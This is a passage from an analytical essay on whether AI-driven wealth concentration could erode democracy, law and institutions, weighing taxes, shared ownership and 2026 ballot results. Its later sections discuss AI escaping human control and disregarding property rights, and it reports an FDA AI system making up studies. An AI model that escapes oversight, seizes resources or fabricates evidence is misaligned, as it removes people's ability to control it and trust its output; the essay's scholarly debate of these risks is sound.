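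Elites have also taken the vote back. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson's model of 2000 rules out such reversals by assuming that voting rights are permanent, on the grounds that excluding people becomes difficult once they have formed parties. Their later *Theory of Political Transitions* discusses military coups in Latin America that were meant to reduce redistribution. These reversals show that rights are not secure once granted, and that being needed does not secure them either, since French employers depended on their workers as much in 1850 as in 1848.

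To cancel voting rights, a government needs officials to remove names from the register, judges to allow it and soldiers to suppress protests. As long as people do these jobs, they can refuse. Democracy may therefore depend on the labour of a fairly small number of soldiers, police and officials rather than the whole workforce. A country could automate its farms, factories and offices and remain a democracy if it kept people in those posts and they stayed loyal to the constitution. But a government that automated its police and army first might be able to ignore voters while most of them still had jobs. Researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them, expect states to stop depending on human officials and soldiers at roughly the same time as employers stop depending on workers.

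## How laws and social conventions could weaken

One safeguard against powerful people who break the law is that officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Another is that ordinary people expect each other to follow the rules and to act against anyone who doesn't. AI could weaken both, and some legal scholars think it would do so even if everyone owned an equal share of it.

### What holds a convention up

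A convention is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it, whether or not a law requires it. Driving on the right needs little enforcement, since nobody gains by being the only one on the left. Rules that restrain the powerful are harder to maintain, because the powerful gain by breaking them unless other people impose consequences.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) explains how such rules can hold without a police force. In its model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can profit by cheating either of them. A buyer can respond only by not buying for a while. Suppose, with invented figures, that cheating earns the seller $15 and each buyer's boycott costs the seller $10, so it takes both boycotts to deter cheating. Boycotting also costs each buyer $2 in missed trade, and if both join, honest dealing afterwards is worth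 $6 to each. A buyer then expects to gain from joining only if they think the other is more than one-third likely to join.

The buyers may also disagree about what counts as cheating, so they need a public source of verdicts that both consult. In medieval Iceland, an official called the Law Speaker filled this role. Unless the verdicts are clear, stable and impartial, neither buyer can predict what the other will do.

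In this model, wealth can defeat the law, because a seller who has grown so rich that each boycott costs only $5 can ignore both buyers. Hadfield and Weingast argue that systems of privilege tend to fail because buyers who get no protection have no reason to join a boycott. But they add that the law has to protect only the people whose help is essential to enforcement. If automated police could enforce the rules alone, the rules would no longer need to serve anyone except the people who controlled the police.

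A few lawbreakers can also bring down a rule that most people would rather keep. Suppose that ten companies compete and the law bans dumping waste in rivers. Dumping saves a company $1 million a year, plus $1 million for each rival that already dumps, because those rivals can undercut its prices. The expected penalty is $3.5 million a year. If three companies dump, each of the other seven would save $4 million by dumping too, which is more than the penalty, so all ten could end up breaking the law even if most of them prefer the ban.

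| Rivals already dumping | Gain from dumping | Expected penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1m | $3.5m | Obey |
| 2 | $3m | $3.5m | Obey |
| 3 | $4m | $3.5m | Dump |
| 9 | $10m | $3.5m | Dump |

If the two largest companies become too powerful to prosecute, they start dumping and the other eight still obey the law. If a third company becomes that powerful, the remaining seven also start dumping, although they face the same law and penalty as before. Resuming prosecution of the three would not stop the dumping, because by then each company has nine rivals that dump. To stop it, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million, almost three times what used to be enough.

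Real companies and people respond to more than money. Hadfield and Weingast cite research in which people were more likely to obey rules that they believed treated them fairly. A belief that the law is fair could keep some of the seven obeying it for a time, but seeing the three largest go unpunished would be unlikely to strengthen that belief.

Rules also depend on people who are in a position to refuse orders. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disobeyed orders in 1983 by not passing on an early-warning system's report of American missiles. The report turned out to be false. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI systems cannot replace such people, because the systems risk nothing and have no motive to challenge a superior.

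AI systems already refuse some requests, but copies of one system tend to refuse or comply together. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officials to carry it out, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. With ten copies of one AI model, each as likely to refuse as an official, it might be only 10 per cent. A developer could train the model to refuse unlawful orders far more reliably than people do, but whoever controlled the model could also remove that training from all ten copies at once.

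### Repeal, non-enforcement and replacement

A rule can weaken when a legislature repeals it, when officials stop enforcing it against the rich, or when the people who applied it lose their jobs. Repeal is the easiest of these to notice. When France restricted the vote in 1850, opponents knew what had changed and which law they wanted restored.

A law can weaken without any change to its text if agencies stop enforcing it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reports that by October 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. Sometimes agencies want to enforce the law but lack the capacity. *Algorithmic A-Legality* cites the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz, who says that large technology companies move easily across borders, while enforcement falls to many small and underfunded agencies. Trade-secret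 law can also hide how these companies' products work, including products that governments use on their own citizens.

Replacing people can change how a rule works even if enforcement officially continues. According to Georgetown Law, the civil rights division of the US Justice Department lost 70 per cent of its attorneys. Hartzog and Silbey say that the "Department of Government Efficiency" (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in 2025, eliminated posts whose holders could have resisted questionable decisions and handed their work to automated systems.

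These American cases show how rules can weaken, but they are poor evidence that wealth was the cause. An elected administration made the cuts, and many of its voters may have wanted them. DOGE is the closest case to wealth eroding institutions, since the richest person in the world ran it, but he did so with the president's permission.

Some kinds of damage also take longer to repair than others. A new legislature can restore a repealed law in a day. A new prosecutor can resume enforcement almost as quickly, although by then compliance may have collapsed, as it did among the ten companies. Replacing several hundred experienced lawyers takes years, and even longer if nobody has been training new ones.

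### The case that AI harms institutions by design

Hartzog and Silbey, who teach law at Boston University, argue that AI damages institutions even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as law or medicine. Organisations such as courts and hospitals put those norms and values into practice. These organisations rely on expertise, a hierarchy in which identifiable people answer for decisions, and working relationships. They also have to adapt. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to preventing birth defects after the polio vaccine succeeded.

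Hartzog and Silbey first argue that AI erodes expertise. When one employee takes over from another, the newcomer learns the work and adapts it to new circumstances. An organisation that gives the work to AI loses this learning and adaptation, and its remaining staff get less practice. Staff must also spend time finding and fixing the AI's mistakes. Employees of the US Food and Drug Administration reported that Elsa, an AI system used in its approval process, made up studies. As evidence of declining skills, Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which office workers said they put less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Hartzog and Silbey also claim that AI rarely produces original ideas, but this is out of date now that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics.

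They also argue that AI removes opportunities for people to question decisions. If an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that the cost has gone up. In the Netherlands, an automated system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left them without recourse. This is strong evidence of harm, but the scandal also brought down the government in 2021, which shows that parliament and the press could still hold officials to account.

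A final argument is that AI isolates people. Workers who deal mostly with software, especially software that flatters them, get less practice at handling disagreement. In one survey, about half of the people who had received "workslop", AI output that creates more work than it saves, thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability. In another, half of students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers.

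Hartzog and Silbey apply these premises to four institutions:

- A judge who follows a system that nobody can explain cannot give a defendant reasons for a sentence.
- University students who leave the thinking to AI do not become experts.
- Cheap AI text buries the work of journalists, and newsrooms that rely on AI have fewer people willing to anger the powerful.
- Neighbours who shop, learn and seek comfort through AI meet less often, so they have fewer chances to build trust.

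They conclude that current AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions".

The evidence for the premises is real but narrow. Much of it comes from surveys in which individuals report their own effort or feelings, which are a weak guide to how a court changes over twenty years. The main source on civic life is the political scientist Robert Putnam, whose data show Americans withdrawing from their communities from the 1960s onwards, long before AI could have been the cause.

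Hartzog and Silbey's conclusion depends much more on their view of what institutions are than on their evidence. If a court is by definition a place where people reason with each other, then a machine that decides cases destroys the court, even if its verdicts are fair. Someone who values courts mainly for settling disputes correctly could accept all their evidence and still reject the conclusion.

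Their objection to unexplained decisions holds whether or not human relationships matter for their own sake, because in the model with two buyers, people cannot act together on verdicts they cannot predict. But the objection would not apply to a system that published its reasons and allowed appeals to a person. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper highly but similarly says that its criticism fits current approaches to AI rather than every possible one.

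### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response in January 2026. He mainly objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with, according to the abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. They seem to have in mind ideal institutions, where courts hold everyone to account and universities inquire freely. Actual institutions often fail at this, and AI might make some of their failings less severe, for example by giving imperfect help to people who cannot afford a lawyer and would often otherwise get none.

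Law professor Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers in April 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He mentions that Suffolk has embraced AI enthusiastically and that Perlman used the AI model Claude to draft the response. Horwitz considers the objection reasonable but somewhat beside the point, because the two sides use different standards. Perlman weighs drawbacks against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey favor precaution because they see the possible loss as catastrophic and irreversible.

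The case for precaution therefore depends heavily on the damage being irreversible, which Hartzog and Silbey assert more than they demonstrate. The example of the ten companies shows one way damage could outlast its cause, but it doesn't establish that AI would do such lasting damage to courts or universities.

Horwitz doubts that AI is the original cause, because he thinks respect for roles and hierarchy had already collapsed. He compares AI to an accelerant poured over a burning house. His main example is the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters revolted against the editor of the opinion pages and the publisher gave in. The example also shows a tension in the argument he is reviewing, because Hartzog and Silbey want institutions to have both firm hierarchies and people who defy their superiors, and the reporters could claim to be such people.

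### Going to court without a lawyer

Records from the US federal courts offer a partial test of Perlman's comparison. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers accounted for about 11 per cent of cases for two decades, then 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. If the number of other cases had stayed the same, this increase would mean 63 per cent more cases without a lawyer.

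The rise was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where a complaint is mainly a clear account of what happened. It was almost absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. The share with AI-generated text rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026.

Shah and Levy state that they have not identified a causal effect, and Georgetown Law offers other explanations. Filings were already rising in 2021, household debt was growing, and the largest jump came in 2025, as federal agencies were retreating from enforcement. The two also disagree about whether the share rose during the Great Recession. Shah and Levy cite research that found it stable, whereas Georgetown Law reads their data as showing a rise from 10 to 14 per cent between 2008 and 2012. If Georgetown Law is right, economic hardship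 alone could account for much of the recent increase. The AI detector can also make mistakes, although it wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period.

It is less clear whether the new litigants gained much. Georgetown Law notes that people without lawyers have recently lost slightly less often and settled slightly more often. But *Artificial Access to Justice*, another analysis of federal complaints, finds that those flagged as AI-written won no more often and were more likely to be dismissed. Both findings could be true if AI encourages first-time litigants with weak claims to sue. In that case, a lower success rate would not mean that AI had harmed them, since many would not otherwise have sued. *The New Pro Se* (2026) concludes that access has widened unevenly and does not necessarily lead to success.

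Courts also have more work to do. By mid-2025, cases without lawyers were generating 158 per cent more docket entries in their first 180 days than before AI, according to Shah and Levy. Each entry, such as a motion or an order, takes up a court's time, and only Congress can add permanent judgeships. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* describes a plaintiff named Sauve, who was living in his car. After a judge dismissed his first complaint, he used ChatGPT and Claude to write a new one, along with 50 additional filings. Staff had to read and catalogue all of them before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz ordered the court to shred anything further from Sauve and called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts".

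This case fits Hartzog and Silbey's three premises poorly, because the judge kept his expertise, made the decision himself and gave reasons. The strain came from the volume of paperwork, a danger they mention only in passing. The court adapted by barring one litigant, but if judges did this routinely, people would lose some of the access to courts that AI had given them.

Wider access could also make up for some of the government's failures to enforce the law. A borrower cheated by a lender can sometimes sue even if the government has dropped its own case, and AI makes suing cheaper. In the example of the ten companies, enough private lawsuits could keep the expected penalty above the gain from dumping, even if prosecutors ignored the largest firms.

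### Where concentrated wealth makes a difference

Little of this depends on who owns AI. If every court used a free model that nobody owned, clerks would lose practice just as quickly, and judges could follow its output just as blindly. Sauve had almost no money. AI could therefore erode institutions without any rise in inequality, so such erosion is not evidence that wealth caused it. Hartzog and Silbey treat inequality mainly as a root problem that reform must address, though they also expect the wealthy to benefit if AI divides the public.

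Who owns a supplier matters more when a public body cannot work without it, because the owners can then refuse the body service. Musk says he did this when Ukraine asked him to extend Starlink. Hartzog and Silbey expect companies to sell AI cheaply at first and then embed it more deeply in government. Oracle already markets AI to local governments for hearing complaints, allocating health care and predicting crime. *Algorithmic A-Legality* quotes an executive of Palantir, a software company, as saying in 2021 that the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system".

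Such dependence can be avoided. When commercial legal databases offered law schools discounts in exchange for training students on their platforms, universities helped build free public databases. But copying court judgments into a database is much cheaper than training a leading AI model, so public bodies would probably have to rely on models that others had released for free.

Private terms can also take the place of public rules. If a city takes complaints through a chatbot, the provider's usage policy may limit what residents can raise, even though no council voted on it. Hartzog and Silbey quote the historian Jill Lepore, who objects that Anthropic's employees wrote the principles that guide its AI without public deliberation. The employees' sources included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Unlike a national government, a small town probably can't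 insist on its own terms in a contract.

Money matters most directly in legal help, because AI also lowers costs for those who already have lawyers. Suppose a debt collector recovers the money in half of its lawsuits. If AI cuts the cost of each suit from $300 to $100, suing becomes profitable for debts above $200 instead of $600, and the collector can sue many more people. Georgetown Law reports evidence that corporate filers already use AI in debt cases, which they often win because the borrower never responds.

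US Chief Justice John Roberts has said that AI could help match legal resources with urgent needs. In *Equal Justice and Generative AI*, Markovic considers such hopes too simple. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) explains that rules against practising law without a licence may keep consumers from using AI's full capabilities. A large company can use the same tools through its own lawyers. In a longer report for AI as Normal Technology, the same researchers distinguish legal outputs, such as documents, from the outcomes clients want. A tenant can use AI to answer a landlord's ten-page motion, but if the landlord's lawyers reply with a hundred pages, she may be no closer to keeping her home.

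## Whether taxes and shared ownership could reverse the concentration

A country worried about concentrated wealth could tax its richest families or give everyone else a share of what they own. If either worked, AI might still make a few people extremely rich, but the damage to institutions would more likely be temporary. Economists understand fairly well what most of these policies would do, but it is much less clear whether governments would adopt them, or could enforce them once machines did most of the work.

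### What each tax would do

Piketty's remedy was a yearly tax on capital, at rates that rise with the size of the fortune. Trammell and Patel want the same for an automated economy. Suppose again that one group owns 70 per cent of all wealth, and that its wealth grows at 8 per cent a year while everyone else's grows at 5 per cent. A yearly tax of 3 per cent on the group's wealth would cancel its advantage. What happens to its share then depends on what everyone else does with the revenue:

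| Policy | Group's share of wealth after 50 years |
|---|---|
| No tax | 90% |
| 3% tax, recipients spend the money | 70% |
| 3% tax, recipients invest the money | 35% |

These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that the tax does not change how much the rich save. In today's economy, lower saving would reduce output somewhat, but growth would continue because it comes mainly from better technology. In a fully automated economy, growth would come from accumulating machines, so lower saving would slow it permanently. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth because they see essentially no other way to limit inequality.

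An inheritance tax would probably do less to discourage saving. People tend to care less about their heirs' money than about their own, and around half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned to. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. The tax's weakness is that it applies only once a generation. In the example, the rate needed to offset the richer group's faster growth would be 57 per cent if fortunes passed to heirs every 30 years. It would rise to 92 per cent if people lived so long that fortunes changed hands every 90 years, and the tax would never apply to owners who did not die.

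Governments can tax land and other natural resources without driving them abroad or reducing their supply. But such taxes can't raise much, because revenue can't exceed what the resources earn, which is about 5 per cent of world income. If an acre earns $100 a year and the tax on it is $110, nobody will want to own it. If a government took all the income from natural resources and paid it out equally, an income Gini coefficient of 0.95 would fall only to about 0.90. Urban land could yield more, because people and businesses pay to be near each other. Natural resources' share of income might also rise in the distant future, if solar panels and robot factories filled the available land.

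### Whether ownership matters if everyone can consume

A flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, avoids most of the damage to saving. Because the rate is the same every year, the tax gives nobody a reason to spend now instead of saving. Suppose 99 people spend $10,000 a year each and one person spends $1 million. A 20 per cent tax raises $398,000, or $3,980 per person. The 99 each pay $2,000 in tax, so they come out $1,980 ahead.

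For the same reason, the tax takes little from people who save nearly everything. An owner with $100 billion who spends $50 million a year would pay $10 million, or 0.01 per cent of the fortune. Trammell and Patel accept that under such a tax capital would still become completely concentrated in the long run.

A consumption tax leaves unspent fortunes untaxed, which may be acceptable if the only worry is poverty. A fortune that its owner never spends takes no food or housing from anyone, and the machines it finances may produce goods that everyone else consumes. Someone worried only about poverty should therefore prefer the consumption tax, because it does less harm to growth.

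A tax on spending would not do much to limit the political power that comes with great wealth. Musk spent nothing when he refused to extend Starlink to Sevastopol, so the tax would not have affected that decision. It would also do little to discourage campaign spending. A 20 per cent tax on the roughly $450 million that Musk spent on the 2026 elections would have cost him another $90 million, which is less than 0.01 per cent of a trillion-dollar fortune. Trammell and Patel conclude that anyone who objects to concentrated wealth for political reasons needs taxes that take a larger share of larger fortunes.

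They also suggest that spreading power is the main reason to keep private property at all in an automated economy. Otherwise the state might as well own all the capital and share out the proceeds equally. That would solve the consumption problem but worsen the political one, since a few officials would control everything the three hundred families had owned.

### Why automation could make capital harder to tax

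Machines rarely move, but their owners can build the next ones in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax on capital, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. Call the starting amount in each country 1 and the yearly return r. If the investor reinvests all returns, total capital after t years is 2 × (1 + r)^t, of which 1 is still in the high-tax country. The low-tax country then has twice as much as the other when

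2 × (1 + r)^t − 1 = 2

At a 5 per cent return, this takes a little over eight years (Trammell and Patel say around a decade). At 100 per cent, it happens within a year.

The calculation assumes that the machines in the high-tax country last. Graphics processors, however, lose 30 per cent of their value each year. If the machines lose value at that rate and the investor replaces them abroad, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax country after one year, even if the return after depreciation is only 5 per cent. Rapid obsolescence therefore makes it easier for owners to escape a tax.

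Today capital has to stay near workers who can use it. A factory that runs itself could be built in an empty desert, and eventually perhaps in international waters or outer space, where no country could tax it.

A government could instead tax its residents on their capital, wherever it is held, because people are less willing to move abroad than to invest there. This works only if other countries report what those residents own. In 2010 the United States ended Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on American payments to any foreign bank that did not report its American clients. Switzerland had far more to lose from a dispute than the United States did, but Trammell and Patel fear that a tax haven full of robot factories could outgrow the countries that tried to put pressure on it. They see some hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce,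 but call it tenuous.

These are reasons to expect more trouble late in automation than early. Tax havens now have small economies, and a handful of countries have most of the world's advanced data centres, so an agreement among those countries would be easier to enforce now than after full automation.

### Giving people shares

Governments could try to make everyone an owner instead of taxing owners every year. The mildest version would help small investors buy the same assets as large investors. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest deposits more freely and making it easier for fast-growing firms to list on a stock exchange. They also suggest making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as US law already requires of foundations.

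Anthropic's recent listing gives an idea of how much better access to shares would achieve. In November 2026 the company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued it at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), so the sale covered about 6 per cent of the company. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of these shares for small investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). They bought about 15 per cent of the shares sold (Yicai, *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者*, 2026), or about 0.9 per cent of the company. Anyone can now buy more on the exchange, but the company was already worth $965 billion in May, when the public could not buy its shares directly.

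Access also doesn't help people who have no money to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent owned no stocks in 2022. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes accounts that would give adults a stake in technology stocks. Amodei has suggested similar "universal capital accounts".

Accounts of this kind would spread ownership only if people kept the shares. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who went on to control those companies. Trammell and Patel consider a legal limit on how much of their assets people may spend. This would stop families from using up capital that they and their heirs will depend on, but it would also prevent the poor from doing as they liked with their own property.

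A public wealth fund avoids this problem because the state holds the shares and pays out the income. The most ambitious plan is Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, paid in stock, that would give the fund half of each AI company with more than $200 million in yearly sales. The fund could pay out 5 per cent of its value each year for dividends and public services, and Sanders expects the dividends to start at about $1,000 a person.

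An annual payment of $1,000 per person is a high estimate. Paying that to 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, it would have to hold $6.8 trillion in shares. If that were half of the companies' shares, the companies would have to be worth $13.6 trillion, nine times as much as Anthropic. This is conceivable if the tax also covers the AI businesses of companies like Microsoft and Google. But the fund could not sell shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms make no profit yet.

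The bill addresses power more than the other proposals do. The fund would vote its shares, and Sanders wants it to block decisions that would destroy large numbers of jobs. The president would appoint the fund's seven board members and the Senate would confirm them. This would give voters some control over the AI companies in a healthy democracy, but if the president had already subdued the legislature, it would give the president half the votes in every large AI company, a position close to that of the oil monarchs.

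American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* objects that a government with shares in the leading companies would have reason to protect them from competitors. This seems right, especially if every voter's dividend depended on those companies' profits. A government that owned shares in Standard Oil might not have broken it up. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may be interested in public stakes partly as insurance against regulation. The risk of favoritism would be smaller if a public fund held shares across the whole economy, because it would gain little from protecting any one company.

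### What economists and the public support

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the participants in its survey about six policies that might soften AI's economic effects. It published these figures for four of them:

| Policy | Economists in favour | Economists opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers | 71.8% | 19.9% | – |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 38.2% | 47.9% |
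| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 56.8% | 57.1% |
| Tax on computing power | – | 45.9% | – |

The other two were better unemployment insurance and a large federal programme of AI research. None of the six would tax fortunes or give people shares, so we can't tell from the survey whether economists would support the remedies that Trammell and Patel think necessary.

Retraining, the policy economists favour most, would do little to broaden ownership. If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect labour force participation to fall by 3.5 percentage points by 2030 and retraining to restore one of those points. Under full automation, there would be few jobs to retrain for. The economists gave retraining only a 10 per cent chance of becoming law, so even a cheap measure with broad expert support may not be enacted.

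Economists and the public differ sharply on job guarantees. Economists may be judging the policy by its effect on output, while many voters want work for its own sake. A basic income would keep people fed, but economists expect it to lower labor force participation by two percentage points, which would leave fewer people able to strike.

### What voters and governments did in 2026

The most direct test of whether voters would tax large fortunes was California's Proposition 40, which proposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of the state's billionaires, mostly to pay for health care. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, according to the count reported on 9 November in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). The union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion and plans to try again in 2028.

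Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Billionaires had put it on the ballot to counter the wealth tax, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). Only another ballot measure can undo the ban (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). Californians can still restore the power to tax wealth, so this is not yet institutional erosion. But they would have to win a statewide vote against the same opponents, whereas before, a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature might have been enough.

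Opponents outspent supporters by about ten to one. Their $378 million was less than 0.4 per cent of what the tax was supposed to raise, so the campaign was worth the money to them even if it made the tax's defeat only 0.4 percentage points more likely. Few political campaigns offer donors such a large potential return, which may be why spending seems to have been more effective here than it was for AI donors in the congressional races.

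It is still hard to know how much the money mattered. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the tax from the start, as did the state's largest teachers' union. Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax, a reasonable worry in a state that depends heavily on rich taxpayers. That argument might have convinced even voters who had seen no advertisements.

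Taxes on high incomes did much better. Washington voters upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates for higher incomes, including 8.4 per cent above $1 million. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on incomes of that size. Californians themselves extended an existing tax increase on incomes over $371,000. ABC News reports that spending on the Washington and Colorado measures was tiny compared with spending on Proposition 40.

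These results show that voters are willing to tax the rich, but an income tax doesn't cover most of the growth in the largest fortunes. If an owner's shares rise by $800 million in a year and the owner sells none, the gain usually isn't taxable income. Proposition 40 would have taxed those shares, but only once. A fortune that grows at 8 per cent a year makes up a 5 per cent loss in about eight months.

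Proposals for public stakes in AI companies had support from unlikely allies but made little progress. President Trump told reporters in June that the American public could become "a partner" in the industry. OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund, and Altman was suggesting a 5 per cent stake in each leading company, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). On Sanders's assumptions, stakes of that size would pay about $100 a person each year.

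The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the White House had released no details by July, and that companies might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. The bill had almost no chance in a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victory in November improves its prospects, but Newsom's opposition to Proposition 40 suggests that many Democrats would not vote for the bill. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in AI companies, which is about £7 per inhabitant.

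### Whether large levelling requires a catastrophe

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that inequality has fallen substantially only after mass-mobilisation wars, revolutions, state collapse or deadly epidemics. In Japan, the share of income received by the richest 1 per cent fell from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1913, when the modern tax began, to 77 per cent by the end of the First World War.

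If Scheidel is right, AI could make inequality even harder to reverse than his history suggests, because several of these levellers depended on the need for labour. The Black Death raised wages by making workers scarce, but in an automated economy robots would keep working through an epidemic. Governments taxed the rich heavily in the world wars partly because they were asking millions of other people to fight, and a government with an army of machines would not need to make that bargain. Automated police could also defeat a revolution, which would leave only the collapse of the state, a remedy few people would choose.

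Sweden is a good case against Scheidel's thesis. It stayed out of both world wars, yet the share of wealth held by its richest 1 per cent fell from more than half in the early twentieth century to around a fifth by 1980. In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), the economist Daniel Waldenström attributes most of the levelling in Western countries to ordinary people buying homes and saving for pensions, and much less to the destruction of fortunes. Scheidel replies that the wars affected neutral countries too, and Sweden did raise taxes sharply while preparing to defend itself. But the levelling continued for decades after 1945, so war can hardly explain all of it.

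Income inequality also fell in most Latin American countries in the 2000s, in peacetime and mostly under elected governments. Low-paid workers' wages rose faster than other people's, and governments gave cash to poor families. The fall was modest, and high prices for the region's exports contributed to it. Scheidel treats it as a possible exception that has yet to prove lasting.

Scheidel's evidence is also less discouraging than it looks, because in most of the societies he studies poor people could not vote. Democracies in which all adults can vote have existed for only about a century, so peaceful reform has had few chances to appear in the record. But inequality has risen since about 1980 in many rich democracies at peace, including the United States, and their voters have not reversed it.

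The peaceful cases have a different limitation, which is that they depended on wages. Swedes bought their homes and pensions out of wages, and wages accounted for much of the fall in inequality in Latin America. Under full automation, people could no longer build wealth this way, so governments would have to transfer capital directly, and few have done so on a large scale without a war or a revolution. They could start while most people still earn wages and can save part of what they receive. If they wait, they will face owners with much larger fortunes, who can afford a campaign like California's every year.

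## Whether wealth could concentrate this far while humans stay in control

Every remedy for concentrated wealth assumes that people still decide who owns the machines. A tax works only if a government can collect it, and a public fund works only if AI companies pay dividends to whoever holds their shares. Critics of the scenario doubt this assumption. They argue that if AI becomes strong enough to replace all human labour, there is little reason to expect people to keep directing it or property law to keep binding it. If AI stays weaker than that, they expect labour to remain scarce and wages to rise as machines accumulate, which would limit concentration. If they are right, wealth would become extremely concentrated only if humans lost control, and the third premise, that no loss of control is needed, would be false.

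### The unstated assumptions

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Trammell and Patel in January 2026 with *Dos Capital*. He accepts that their conclusion follows from their premises, but only after adding several that they left unstated:

- The world continues to support human life.
- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- Humans still control their own decisions and invest sensibly, although AI systems can easily outthink them.
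- Everyone respects private property indefinitely, however much one person owns.

Mowshowitz thinks there is little reason to expect any of these to hold. AI systems that could do all work would also be the best investors, and he expects them to end up running such a world. In the Stratechery essay, Ben Thompson similarly finds it odd to suppose that AI could become so capable and still obey humans and the property law of 2025. He considers an AI that escapes human control more realistic.

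Trammell and Patel limited their claim to what follows if Piketty's model applies to an automated economy, and wrote that they would not include every other consequence of advanced AI. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit finds such limits inadequate in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), which cites their essay as an example of what he criticises. A narrow model is useful if its author marks clearly where it stops applying, but readers tend to take the result as a forecast. Kulveit illustrates the danger with an analysis that rests on ten assumptions, each 60 per cent likely to be right, so the chance that all ten hold is only 0.6 per cent.

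That multiplication is valid only if the assumptions are independent, and Mowshowitz's four are not. If they were independent and each 60 per cent likely, the chance of all four holding would be 13 per cent. But if there is a 60 per cent chance that AI reliably obeys people, and each assumption is independently 90 per cent likely when it does, the chance is at least 39 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how much the four assumptions depend on whether very capable AI would obey.

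### Whether property rights would survive

The sharpest criticism is that owning property may not keep humans in control. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a legal title held against a superintelligent AI to a claim written in crayon and waved at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, adds that property rights have not historically held up well through changes this large. Kulveit mocks people who admit that their labour may lose its value but trust that their AI shares never will. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) had already argued that humans would not stay in charge by default even if they owned all the capital at the start.

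In his own essay, Kulveit describes a typical property right as a row in a database that a state or company maintains. The row has value only while the state has the force, information and will to back it. So anyone who assumes that property rights will remain stable is also assuming something about who governs.

In the 1530s, for example, England's monasteries were among the country's largest landowners, but they had no army. Henry VIII took their land, largely through acts of Parliament, and the crown sold much of it to other landowners, who kept it.

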